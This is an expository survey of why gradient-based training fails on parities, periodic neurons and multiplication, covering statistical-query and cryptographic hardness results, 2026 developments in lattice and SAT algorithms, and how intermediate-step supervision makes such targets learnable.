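The bound is just 22,000 steps at n = 1,000 but about 10⁴³ at n = 1,000,000. It is proved only for n above some unspecified threshold. These figures don't estimate how long training would take, because the exponent ⅓ comes from the proof, which would work for any exponent below ½.

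The second application concerns targets whose frequency does not grow with n, where the difficulty depends on the information exponent p. The bound is roughly n^(p−1) steps, or n steps if p is 1. Ben Arous and colleagues found the same rate, but they rescaled the weights to length 1 after every step, and their analysis requires a very small step size, about 10⁻⁶ for p = 3 and n = 10,000. At these values, the new bound allows step sizes up to about 0.01, ignoring logarithms, and it does not fix the length of the weights.

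A version for deep networks covers products such as

tanh(u₁·x) · tanh(u₂·x) · … · tanh(u_k·x)

where the u's are hidden directions at right angles to one another. Each factor is a smoothed sign, which makes the product a Gaussian counterpart of a parity of k bits. Its information exponent is k, so SGD needs about n^(k−1) steps, in line with the results for sparse parities. For deep networks, however, the first layer has to be much narrower than n, and Barzilai and Shamir assume rather than prove that the gradient condition number stays bounded.

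### What is still unproved for plain SGD

None of these theorems shows that plain SGD on an ordinary network fails to learn a parity of n/2 bits from correct labels. Barzilai and Shamir's general theorem allows inputs of ±1, but both of its applications use Gaussian inputs. The symmetry result for plain SGD assumes noisy labels and a different target. The proofs for parities, including Shoshani and Shamir's proof for the full parity, assume that noise is added to the gradient.

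The bounds for unmodified SGD also assume small steps, fresh examples, and a linear loss, under which the units of a two-layer network do not affect one another's gradients. Barzilai and Shamir expect the bounds to extend to larger batches with the same total number of examples. But the experiments with repeated batches showed that using an example twice can make some targets easier to learn. It is also unknown whether the gradient condition number becomes large only in contrived networks.

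Abbe and Sandon conjecture a simpler test, based on the average squared correlation between the target and an untrained network with random Gaussian weights. If this average shrinks faster than every power of 1/n, they expect both GD and SGD to fail to learn the target in a polynomial number of steps, even without added noise.

The evidence that ordinary SGD cannot learn parities of about half the bits is still partly experimental. Standard networks do no better than chance at around 30 bits, and their training time on sparse parities grows roughly as the statistical-query bounds predict. Random starting weights of ±1 make the full parity learnable, but they do not help with the parity of a random half of the bits. The constructions that learn such parities rely on starting weights that contain a learning program, or on repeated restarts to find one.

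## Which functions can no efficient method learn?

When the labels are correct, Gaussian elimination learns parities that gradient descent fails to learn, so this failure is a weakness of gradient descent and other methods that use only averages. But if standard cryptography is secure, there are some functions that no polynomial-time method can learn, and small networks can represent many of them.

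### Pseudorandom functions

A pseudorandom function takes a secret key and an input and returns an output, such as a single bit. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but without it no polynomial-time procedure can tell the outputs from coin flips. Like any fast program, the function fits into a network of polynomial size, with the key stored in the weights.

Suppose an efficient learner could train on examples of a pseudorandom function and then predict new labels with 51% accuracy. An attacker who doesn't know whether a set of labels comes from the function or from coin flips could train the learner on some of them and test it on 40,000 others. If the labels are coin flips, the training examples carry no information about the others, so the accuracy is 50%, with a standard error of about 0.25 percentage points. If the labels come from the pseudorandom function, the accuracy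 is about 51%, four standard errors higher. The attacker could therefore tell the two apart, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function. So no efficient learner can even weakly learn the function.

This argument makes no assumption about how the learner works. The learner may inspect individual examples, and it may return any program as its answer, not just a function from the target's class. Allowing answers from outside that class is called improper learning.

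Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used a similar argument with public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An attacker can build a training set for the decryption function by encrypting random bits and pairing each encrypted message with its bit. A learner that predicts well on new messages is then decrypting them without the key. This let them show that learning finite automata, which are machines with a limited number of states, is at least as hard as breaking the RSA cryptosystem (recounted in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, Daniely and Vardi, 2021). *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) describes the general method, which is to show that a class of functions can express a cryptographic function, so that a learner for the class would break it.

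Cryptographic bounds cover every efficient algorithm, while statistical-query bounds cover only one kind. But cryptographic bounds depend on an unproved assumption, which statistical-query bounds do not need. Pseudorandom functions would not exist if P equalled NP, meaning that every problem with quickly checkable solutions could also be solved quickly. Assuming that P differs from NP does not seem to be enough, though. Daniely and Vardi explain that an improper learner can return any answer, which makes it hard to base a proof on NP-hard problems, so all known proofs assume something stronger.

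### How noise makes a parity hard

Suppose each label of a parity is wrong with probability 10%. The examples still contain enough information to find the hidden subset S. With n = 100 and 500 examples, the correct subset disagrees with about 50 labels, while every wrong subset almost certainly disagrees with more than 100.

Gaussian elimination no longer works, because errors accumulate as equations are added together. The sum of two equations is wrong 18% of the time, and the sum of ten is wrong 45% of the time. One could instead pick n equations at random, hope that they are all correct, and check the solution against the remaining examples. At n = 100 this succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, which is feasible on a computer. At n = 500 it takes about 10²³ attempts. If the error rate is only 1/n, about one attempt in three succeeds whatever the size of n.

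Cryptographers call this problem learning parity with noise (LPN). For a constant error rate, the fastest known algorithms take time exponential in n/log n, which is only slightly faster than trying every subset.

Learning with errors (LWE) replaces bits with whole numbers modulo q, which wrap around at q like hours on a clock. *TAPAS* (2025), a collection of datasets for training AI systems to attack LWE, calls the problem a foundation of post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. With q = 97 and the secret (3, 5), the input (10, 20) gives 3·10 + 5·20 = 130, or 33 modulo 97. A small random error might change this to 34. Eliminating an unknown requires multiplying equations by numbers as large as 96, which can turn an error of 1 into any number from 1 to 96.

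The evidence that LWE is hard comes from a problem about lattices. A lattice is the set of points reachable by adding whole-number multiples of given vectors. The approximate shortest vector problem asks for a nonzero lattice point whose distance from the origin is within a certain factor of the minimum. An efficient algorithm for random instances of LWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for this problem on every lattice.

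LPN long lacked such a guarantee. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides one for low noise. It shows that if two problems about error-correcting codes are hard in the worst case, then LPN is hard on average at an error rate of n^(−α), for any constant α below 1. For example, when n = 10,000 and α = ½, the error rate is 1%.

Researchers have also trained machine-learning models to break LWE. These attacks succeed when the secret's entries are small and mostly zero, much as ordinary networks learn parities of a few bits. Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*, recovered secrets with more nonzero entries by using larger training sets and repeating examples.

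### How small a hard network can be

A halfspace is the set of inputs that pass one linear threshold test, and an intersection of halfspaces is the set of inputs that pass several such tests. A network with one hidden layer of threshold units can compute whether an input is in an intersection. Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov proved in 2006 that if the approximate shortest vector problem is hard, no efficient method learns intersections of n^ε halfspaces, where n is the number of input bits and ε is any positive constant. With n = 10,000 and ε = ½, that is 100 halfspaces. The inputs are drawn from a non-uniform distribution that comes from the encryption scheme used in the proof, and Zhao notes that the strength of the bound depends on that distribution and on the hardness assumption.

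Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for learning even the intersection of two halfspaces. *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Tiegel, 2024) proves unconditionally that a statistical-query algorithm for learning intersections of k halfspaces needs either exponentially many queries or a precision of n^(−Ω(k)).

Daniely and Vardi extended hardness results to smaller networks by assuming that local pseudorandom generators exist. Such a generator stretches a secret string of bits, the seed, into a much longer string, for example 1,000 bits into a million. Each output bit is the result of applying the same fixed rule to a few seed bits, whose positions are public. The rule can't be just a parity, because Gaussian elimination would then recover the seed. One candidate combines the parity of some of the bits with the majority vote of others, which makes the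 equations nonlinear.

Here the learner sees the positions and the generator's input bits are secret, the reverse of the parity problem. Each training example lists the input positions that one output bit depends on, and its label is the value of that bit. A learner that predicted the labels for new positions would distinguish the generator's output from coin flips.

Daniely and Vardi used this to prove that one hidden layer of ReLU units is already hard to learn if the number of units grows with n, however slowly, and the learner must work for every input distribution. Under a stronger assumption about the candidate rule, they also proved that for a fixed number k of halfspaces, learning takes at least n^(βk) steps. If one conjecture about that rule is true, β can be 1/11, so learning 55 halfspaces would take at least n⁵ steps.

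To handle Gaussian inputs, Daniely and Vardi treat the sign of each Gaussian number as a bit. A ReLU network is continuous, so its output can't jump when an input crosses zero. They therefore make the network output zero if any input is too close to zero. With 100 inputs and a cutoff of 0.001, this affects about 8% of examples. Anyone with examples made of bits can convert them to Gaussian examples by giving each bit a random size and adjusting the label, so a learner for the Gaussian network would also learn the original function.

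In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022), Chen, Gollakota and colleagues found a conversion that needs one fewer layer. It starts from learning with rounding (LWR), a variant of LWE that rounds the result instead of adding a random error. Rounding to the nearest ten, for example, turns 33 into 30. This hides the last digit, as noise would, but the label is still an exact function of the input. Like parity, this function depends only on a weighted sum of the input bits, so one hidden layer can represent it.

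Chen and colleagues also proved, without a cryptographic assumption, that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn networks with two hidden layers from Gaussian inputs and exact labels. Earlier work had suggested that such a result was impossible for real-valued functions, because polynomially many queries can identify the target if any two functions in the class differ on almost every input. That argument doesn't apply to the networks in this proof, because any two of them agree on a sizeable share of inputs.

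Letting the learner choose its own inputs makes networks with one hidden layer efficiently learnable. Chen and colleagues proved that it does not help for deeper networks of some constant depth, if either LWE or the decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) problem is hard. The DDH assumption is older and concerns multiplication in certain finite groups, including elliptic-curve groups.

Some networks are hard to learn even when their weights are not finely tuned. In *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023) let an adversary choose a network's weights, then added random noise to each one. They proved that networks with two hidden layers and a ReLU on the output remain hard to learn after this change, although the noise makes networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs learnable in polynomial time. Because an adversary chooses the original weights,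 the theorem gives little information about networks that arise from ordinary data.

| Source | Hidden layers | Inputs | Assumed to be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klivans and Sherstov | 1, with threshold units | Bits, non-uniform | Approximate shortest vector |
| Daniely and Vardi | 1 | Any distribution | Local generators |
| Daniely and Vardi | 1 | Independent biased bits | Local generators |
| Daniely and Vardi | 2 | Uniform bits | Local generators |
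| Daniely and Vardi | 2, and a ReLU on the output | Gaussian | Local generators |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 | Uniform bits | LWR |
| Chen and colleagues | 2 | Gaussian | LWR |
| Daniely and colleagues | 2, and a ReLU on the output; perturbed weights | Gaussian | Local generators |
| Daniely and colleagues | 1, and a ReLU on the output; perturbed weights | Independent bits plus Gaussian noise | Local generators |

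### A single periodic neuron

The periodic target cos(2πγ w·x) shows how much can depend on a little noise. Here w is a hidden direction of length 1, the inputs are Gaussian, and the frequency γ is at least 2√n. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* lets an adversary shift each label by up to β and finds that the difficulty depends on the size of β:

| Noise β | What is possible |
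|---|---|
| 1 or more | Nothing, since the adversary can set every label to 0 |
| A small constant | About n log(γ/β) examples are enough, but the known algorithm takes exponential time |
| 1/n^C for some constant C | No polynomial-time learner can beat chance, if approximate shortest vector is hard for quantum computers |
| Below about exp(−n³), up to logarithms in the exponent | A polynomial-time algorithm succeeds with n + 1 examples |

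The algorithm for nearly noiseless labels works by undoing the cosine. Because the cosine is symmetric and repeats, a label determines γ w·x only up to a sign and an added whole number. If both were known for every example, one could find w by solving linear equations.

With one input, this is easy to do by hand. Suppose the unknown is v, and the label for x = 1 shows that v lies 0.3 from a whole number. Then v could be 0.3, 0.7, 1.3, 1.7 and so on. The label for x = √2 shows that √2 · v lies 0.3331 from a whole number. Among the candidates up to 10, only 3.3 fits, since √2 · 3.3 ≈ 4.6669. But √2 · 7.3 ≈ 10.3238, so an error of 0.01 in the second distance would make 3.3 and 7.3 indistinguishable.

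With n inputs, every example has its own unknown sign and whole number, and there are too many combinations to try. But any n + 1 vectors in n dimensions satisfy a linear relation, which the learner can compute from the inputs. The same relation holds among the values of γ w·x, which gives one equation in which only the signs and whole numbers are unknown. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm, a standard method for finding short vectors in lattices, solves it in polynomial time if the labels are precise enough. For n = 10, a noise limit of exp(−n³) requires labels correct to more than 400 decimal places, far beyond double precision.

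LLL also finds approximately short vectors, but its approximation factor grows exponentially with the dimension. The hardness result assumes only that no efficient algorithm can find much better approximations, so the two results are consistent. Neither theorem covers noise between the two levels they assume.

### Weak optimisers and hard problems

The gradient bounds for the cosine hold even with exact labels. The LLL algorithm can learn the cosine from exact labels, so the failure there is specific to gradient descent and similar methods. With polynomially small label noise, no efficient method can learn it if the lattice assumption is correct. Parity follows the same pattern, with Gaussian elimination as the method that succeeds on exact labels.

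An efficient algorithm that learns the same targets from the same examples shows that a failure is specific to gradient descent. Showing that the problem itself is hard requires proving that any efficient learner would break a cryptographic assumption. For some targets, such as the mixed-sign ReLU networks without biases when the labels are exact, neither such an algorithm nor such a proof exists.

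For every efficiently learnable class, Abbe and Sandon's construction gives a network on which SGD can learn it. Pseudorandom functions are not efficiently learnable, so no combination of architecture, starting weights and optimiser that runs in polynomial time can learn them unless the designer already knows something about the key.

### The assumptions in late 2026

AI systems found several new cryptographic attacks in the second half of 2026. The learning results assume only that certain problems have no polynomial-time algorithm or, for LWR, no algorithm even slightly slower than polynomial. The learning results therefore still hold if an attack makes a problem only somewhat easier.

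| Assumed to be hard | Learning results that need it | Closest development in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LPN | Parity with wrong labels | None of the attacks below |
| LWE and approximate shortest vector, general lattices | Halfspaces, periodic neuron, label queries | A refuted quantum algorithm |
| LWR | Two hidden layers, exact labels | Attacks on related structured problems |
| Local generators | Small networks, perturbed weights | A subexponential algorithm for k-SAT |
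| DDH | Label queries, as an alternative to LWE | Undisclosed weaknesses, possibly in elliptic curves |

The attack that came closest to breaking the lattice assumptions is a quantum algorithm that Anthropic published on 30 November. It applies to structured lattices, which have extra algebraic symmetry that makes encryption faster. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, gives a running time of n^O(log n) when the number of structured components is fixed, which is far below exponential but more than polynomial. Anthropic found no faster quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no faster classical attack on mainstream cryptosystems of either kind. The learning results above rely on assumptions about unstructured lattices. The encryption standards in use are based on structured ones, but Ryan (2026), in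 *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that their fixed sizes are much too small for the new algorithm to have an advantage.

An Anthropic model's earlier attack on the proposed signature scheme HAWK has less bearing on learning. It concerns the problem of recognising when two structured lattices are the same up to a rotation, and the attack still takes exponential time (Cryptography Engineering, *some notes about anthropics new results*, 2026).

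In August, Daniel Simon announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm that would have solved LWE and the approximate shortest vector problem. This would have removed the basis for believing that the periodic neuron is hard to learn. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that three researchers refuted the claim within ten days. They proved that the algorithm discards too much information to find the secret, whatever the analysis. Bernstein (2026) summarised their computer-checked result as showing that the amount of computation divided by the probability of success is at least 2^(n/9).

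The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October affects local generators. The hypothesis said that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. In k-SAT, the task is to find true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions on k variables each, and 3-SAT is the case k = 3. An OpenAI model found an algorithm whose running time, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is polynomial in the size of the list times

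2^O(n log log n / √log n)

A month later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Finding the seed of a local generator is a k-SAT problem, because each output bit puts a condition on a few seed bits. The algorithm can therefore find the seed in subexponential time, but this is still far from polynomial, so Daniely and Vardi's assumption is intact. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) used ChatGPT to derive attacks on LWE by the same method. These attacks are subexponential under certain conditions, but they too would be useful only at astronomical sizes.

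DDH is the assumption most in doubt. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), one cryptographer infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are affected, based on the list of algorithms that the US National Security Agency wants its users to check. Even if this is correct, a weakness at one key size would not necessarily give a polynomial-time algorithm for DDH in general. If DDH proved false, the result on label queries would still hold under LWE.

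## Which practical tasks do trained networks fail to learn?

Transformers usually fail to learn long multiplication, even for four-digit numbers, when they have to give the product without writing out intermediate steps. Yet children learn a fast method for it at school, and a small network can carry it out for numbers of a fixed length. This makes multiplication different from pseudorandom functions, which, if they exist, no efficient method can learn.

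A transformer keeps one vector for each token (a symbol or piece of text) in its input. In each layer, several attention heads update every vector with a weighted average of information from other positions, and then a small feedforward network processes each vector separately. Language models are transformers that predict the next token, so they write the answer to a multiplication problem one digit at a time.

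A training run can fail because the gradient carries too little information about the target, because the layout of the data suits the network badly, or because the network is too small or too shallow to compute the target.

### Four-digit multiplication

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, with all numbers written units first. When the training data contained only questions and answers, the network got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the products. Extending the training from 13 to 60 passes over the data did not help, and a network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

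Long multiplication shows which digits are difficult. Number the digits of the factors a and b from 0, starting with the units. The running total for column k is the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k, plus the carry from the column before. Its last digit is digit k of the answer, and the rest is the next carry. For 5176 × 9739:

| Column | Digit products | Sum | Carry in | Running total | Digit of the answer |
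|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6·9 | 54 | 0 | 54 | 4 |
| 1 | 6·3 + 7·9 | 81 | 5 | 86 | 6 |
| 2 | 6·7 + 7·3 + 1·9 | 72 | 8 | 80 | 0 |
| 3 | 6·9 + 7·7 + 1·3 + 5·9 | 151 | 8 | 159 | 9 |
| 4 | 7·9 + 1·7 + 5·3 | 85 | 15 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 1·9 + 5·7 | 44 | 10 | 54 | 4 |
| 6 | 5·9 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The network learned digits 0 and 1 first, then digit 7, and eventually digit 2. It never learned digits 3 to 6.

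The number of input digits that affect each digit of the answer could explain this order. Digit 1 depends on four digits of the factors, which have 10,000 possible combinations, so the training data contain about eight examples of each. Digit 2 depends on six digits, which have a million combinations, and digit 3 depends on all eight, which have 100 million. The leading digit of the answer also depends on all eight, but the leading digits of the factors usually give a good estimate of it.

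Digit 3 also resembles a parity in that knowing all but one of the input digits can be no help in predicting it. Suppose a₀ is 1, 3, 7 or 9, and b₃ is equally likely to be any digit. Then the last digit of a₀b₃ is also equally likely to be any digit, so someone who knows the other seven digits but not b₃ has only a one in ten chance of guessing digit 3 of the answer.

After the network learned the outer digits, nearly all of the remaining gradient came from the middle digits, but their loss stayed on a plateau. Following the gradient did not lead to a solution, even though it had not vanished. Bai and colleagues describe the network as stuck in a local optimum, although the plateau could also mean that it was in a flat region like those around parities.

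### Removing written steps gradually

The same two-layer network multiplied all 1,000 test pairs correctly when it was trained differently. At first, the training text included the intermediate steps between the question and the answer, which for 12 × 34 are 48 + 360 and then the running sum 408. After each pass over the data, Bai and colleagues removed eight more tokens from the start of these steps, until only the question and answer were left. The final network answers without written steps, so limited capacity cannot have caused the original failure.

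They then examined how the network multiplies. In the first layer, each attention head combines two digits, one from each factor, and the network stores information about their product at an earlier position in the text. In the second layer, other heads collect the products needed for the next digit of the answer. For digit 2, for example, the network stores information about a₁b₁ and a₀b₂ at the position of b₂, and about a₂b₀ at the position of b₀. A linear formula could recover the running total much more accurately from this network's internal vectors than from those of the network that had failed.

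This suggested a more direct remedy. Bai and colleagues went back to training on questions and answers alone, but added a term to the loss:

loss = error on the answer + λ · average of (zₖ − tₖ)²

Here tₖ is the correct running total for column k, zₖ is a linear readout from an attention head in the second layer, and λ is the weight of the extra term. With this term, the network reached 99% accuracy. The remedy works only if the designer already knows which intermediate quantity is useful, but it shows that the answers alone were not enough to guide training.

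Writing out the steps doesn't help if one of them is too hard. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports 0% accuracy on multi-digit multiplication for tiny transformers that wrote out their working. For 983 × 43, one network found all six partial products but gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. The format required it to add as many as nine numbers in one step, whereas Bai and colleagues' format included running sums.

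### Spaces between the digits

Changing the format of the numbers can also make multiplication learnable, without any intermediate values in the training data. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer transformer with 4.8 million parameters on a million four-digit products. It got 1% of products right when the digits were written next to each other. With a space between the digits, three runs got 89%, 80% and 78% right.

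A transformer predicts each token from the vector at the position before it. Without spaces, the vector at one digit has to represent that digit and also help predict the next one. A space adds a position where the network can prepare the next digit without also having to represent the current one. Satariyan and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation, but they have not separated it from other effects of the spaces, such as extra room for computation. They also trained the version without spaces only once.

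The spaced network learned the outermost digits first and the two middle digits last. The vectors at the spaces lie roughly on a ring, and a vector's position on the ring corresponds to the carry, which ranges from 0 to 30. To check that the network uses this information, Satariyan and colleagues copied the vector at one space from one problem into another that had a different carry but almost always the same column sum. For one of the middle columns, the answer then followed the copied carry in 84% of cases. Most of the network's remaining errors were off by one, as a slightly wrong carry would produce.

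### A cellular automaton with 321 parameters

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) argues that distant digits affect the answer only because the usual format puts the digits in a line and the network has to process them in a fixed number of layers, so the difficulty is not inherent to multiplication. In long multiplication on paper, each step involves only neighbouring cells.

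Wei writes both factors in binary and puts the products aᵢbⱼ into a grid. At each step, values move diagonally towards the first column, where they are added and carried. For 3 × 3, the first column starts as (1, 1, 0, 0), units first. It becomes (1, 2, 1, 0), then (1, 0, 2, 0) and finally (1, 0, 0, 1), which is 9 in binary. A neural cellular automaton, a small network that applies the same rule to every cell and its immediate neighbours, learned this procedure in 15 seconds. It had 321 parameters. It was trained on numbers two to six bits long and correctly multiplied every tested pair of numbers up to 4,096 bits long.

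The experiment changes more than the layout, however. The grid already contains the products of the individual bits, and the network is trained on the correct next state for each intermediate state. The input also includes cos(πv) for each cell value v, which is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so the network does not have to learn to compute parity. The number of steps also grows with the length of the factors, reaching 4,106 for 4,096 bits, while an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers.

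Transformers trained on the same grid also learned to predict single steps but failed on longer numbers when they had to apply the rule repeatedly, so the layout alone is not enough. Wei treats layout and architecture as inseparable and concludes that together they must match the task. The experiment also supplies intermediate results, so it is compatible with the explanation that answers alone provide too little guidance.

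### Full parity in transformers

Transformers can learn sparse parities, but they have much more trouble learning the parity of all the input bits. An attention head that gives every position equal weight computes the share of ones. With 100 bits, flipping one of them might change this share from 0.50 to 0.51, and the rest of the network has to turn that difference into the opposite answer. Large weights can do this, and so can layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a similar size and thereby magnifies small differences.

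Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that this amplification makes a solution fragile. They use average sensitivity, the number of bits whose flip changes the output, averaged over all inputs. For 100-bit inputs, it is 100 for parity, about 8 for a majority vote and 1 for a function that copies the first bit. If a transformer's average sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, even a tiny random change to its weights has a large effect on its output once the inputs are long enough. For a wide transformer that computes parity with outputs of ±1, the average squared change in output approaches 1, the same as if every output became 0.

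Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness, meaning how much a small random change to the weights alters the output, increased with input length for parity but hardly at all for less sensitive functions. In 39 successful runs on 25 bits, sharpness rose abruptly just as the loss fell to zero. This sharpness also helps explain why a transformer that has learned parity on short inputs often fails on longer ones, since a small error in the weights affects the output more as the input grows.

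These results describe the loss surface and do not prove that gradient descent fails to find the solution. Hahn and Rofin discarded unsuccessful runs, so their figures don't give a failure rate. Their theorem applies to very long inputs in encoders, where every position can use the whole input. Most language models are decoders, where each position can use only what came before it.

Limited capacity explains the failure only for single-layer transformers. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved that a one-layer transformer can't compute parity at all input lengths, because its average sensitivity grows only about as fast as √n, where n is the input length. Two layers are enough in principle, though the known constructions rely on impractical features. The paper's four-layer construction needs neither layer normalisation nor position codes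 that depend on input length, and it also works for decoders.

However, Köver, Butoi and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that the settings that compute sensitive functions occupy a vanishingly small region of a transformer's weight space. Parities of a few bits have flatter solutions. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) construct a transformer for sums of ω parities of D bits each and show that its sharpness grows no faster than ωD³.

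He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested more directly whether the training signal causes the failure. They trained decoders on parities of 8 to 256 bits. With only the final answer as the target, accuracy was 66% for 8 bits and 50% for all longer inputs. They then added a target at every position: the parity of the bits up to that point. The network still had to answer in a single pass and could not write out intermediate results for later use. With these added targets, four-layer networks reached at least 99.7% accuracy in 15 of 18 runs. The architecture could therefore compute these parities, but the final answer alone gave too little information for training to find the solution.

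### Modular addition and combined rotations

He and colleagues ran the same comparison on three tasks with 60 possible answers each. In the first, the network adds a sequence of numbers modulo 60, like minutes on a clock. In the second, each token stands for one of the 12 rotations of a tetrahedron together with a number modulo 5, and the network has to combine them all in order. In the third, it combines the 60 rotations of an icosahedron. The table gives the results for four-layer networks on sequences of 128 tokens:

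| Task | Final answer as the only target | Running results as targets |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 60 | Chance (1.7%) | About 100% |
| Tetrahedron rotations and addition modulo 5 | Chance | 25% |
| Icosahedron rotations | Chance | Chance |

Performance on all three tasks stayed at chance without the extra targets, even for sequences of eight tokens. Adding the targets allowed the networks to learn modular addition, so the missing signal was again the cause of that failure.

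On the icosahedron task, the number of layers limits how many rotations a transformer can track. Each layer can carry out only a limited number of successive operations, and under an assumption about circuit complexity, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can beat chance on long sequences in one pass. Networks trained to predict the running result after each rotation could track about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

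The tetrahedron task is harder to classify. Circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for sequences of any length, but the trained networks learned only the part of the answer that does not depend on the order of the rotations. This narrows the answer to four candidates, which gives an accuracy of 25%. He and colleagues conclude that training did not find the circuit for the rest. However, that circuit may need more than four layers, so limited depth could also contribute to the failure.

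### Finding connections in a graph

Training on graphs beyond a network's capacity can prevent it from learning a graph search that it could otherwise compute. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell whether a path links two nodes in graphs with a diameter of up to 3ᴸ. The diameter is the largest number of links on a shortest path between two nodes, so a two-layer transformer can handle graphs whose shortest paths have up to 9 links.

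The network can represent this algorithm, which is correct for graphs within the limit, but whether training finds it depends on the data. Graphs within the limit push the weights towards the algorithm, while larger ones push them towards a rule of thumb based on how many links each node has. When Ye and colleagues removed the larger graphs from the training data, both the simplified transformers and standard ones learned the exact algorithm.

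### The Möbius function

The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if a square greater than 1 divides n. Otherwise it is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, μ(12) = 0 because 4 divides 12, while μ(6) = 1 and μ(30) = −1. The nonzero values are a kind of parity, but the prime factors being counted cannot be read directly from the digits of n.

Nobody knows a fast algorithm for computing the Möbius function of n on an ordinary computer. The obvious method is to factor n, which is hard when n is large. A small network that computes the function may therefore not exist, so the Möbius function is not a clear example of a function that a small network can represent but training fails to find.

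Pozdnyakov (2026) proved in *On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function* that gradient descent with added noise does not learn the Möbius function in a polynomial number of steps. The result applies to fully connected networks of any width and depth that start from Gaussian weights. The network receives an integer as either its digits in a prime base or its remainders after division by many primes, with each digit or remainder encoded as a point on a circle. Like Abbe and Boix-Adserà's proof for functions of bits, the proof uses equivariance, in this case under fixed rotations of these points.

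For binary digits, the result depends on how strongly μ correlates with the parity of any subset of the digits. If n has d binary digits, this correlation is below

2^(−d^(1/10))

once d is large enough. The bound shrinks very slowly. For numbers with 1,024 binary digits, it would be only ¼, so the theorem gives little information about numbers of ordinary size.

The theorem is nevertheless consistent with earlier experiments by Lowry-Duda, who gave transformers the remainders of n after division by small primes. The transformers learned to predict with some success whether μ(n) is zero, but predicted μ(n) itself hardly better than by guessing. The zeros are easier because they are related to divisibility by small primes. About 61% of whole numbers have no square factor, compared with 81% of odd numbers and 41% of even ones. Knowing only whether n is odd or even raises the accuracy of the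 best guess from 61% to 70%. No comparable shortcut is known for the sign of μ(n).

The theorem does not cover these transformers, which learn their own representation of the input and train without added noise, but Pozdnyakov expects them to fail as well. The lack of gradient signal is proved for fully connected networks on very large numbers. A transformer trained on ordinary numbers might also fail because its capacity is limited.

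## How do intermediate steps make a parity learnable?

Transformers that failed to learn multiplication or long parities from answers alone often succeeded when they were also trained on intermediate results. For a parity, we can calculate how much these results help. Suppose the target is the product of k = 10 hidden bits out of n = 100. Each training example includes the final label and the running products: the first hidden bit, the product of the first two, the product of the first three, and so on.

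Each running product equals the previous one times a single new bit, so multiplying two consecutive products cancels everything except that bit. The learner then only has to find which of the 100 input bits always matches the result. Doing this ten times takes 1,000 comparisons, whereas a learner that sees only the final label has to choose among 17 trillion possible subsets. With 20 examples, the chance that a wrong bit matches every time in at least one of the ten steps is about one in a thousand.

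The task stays easy even if the learner isn't designed to use the relation between consecutive products. It can try every pair of values it already has, whether input bits or earlier products, for a total of about 49,000 pairs over all the steps. The product of the right pair has a correlation of 1 with the next value, while that of a wrong pair has a correlation of 0, a difference large enough for gradient descent to detect. A staircase function contains partial products in its label, but a plain parity does not, so someone has to add them to the training data.

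### Parities of line images

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compared training with and without intermediate labels. Each input was a set of k images of 28 × 28 pixels, each showing one straight line with a random position, angle and length. An image had the value +1 if its line sloped upward and −1 if downward, and the label was the product of the k values. A convolutional network, a type designed for images, gave each image a score, and a second network combined the scores into an answer.

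When the final label was the only target, training succeeded with one or two images but made no progress in 20,000 steps with three or more. When the loss also included the correct value of each image, 2,500 steps were enough. A network can easily learn either part of the task by itself, whether recognising the slope of a line or computing a parity of three bits.

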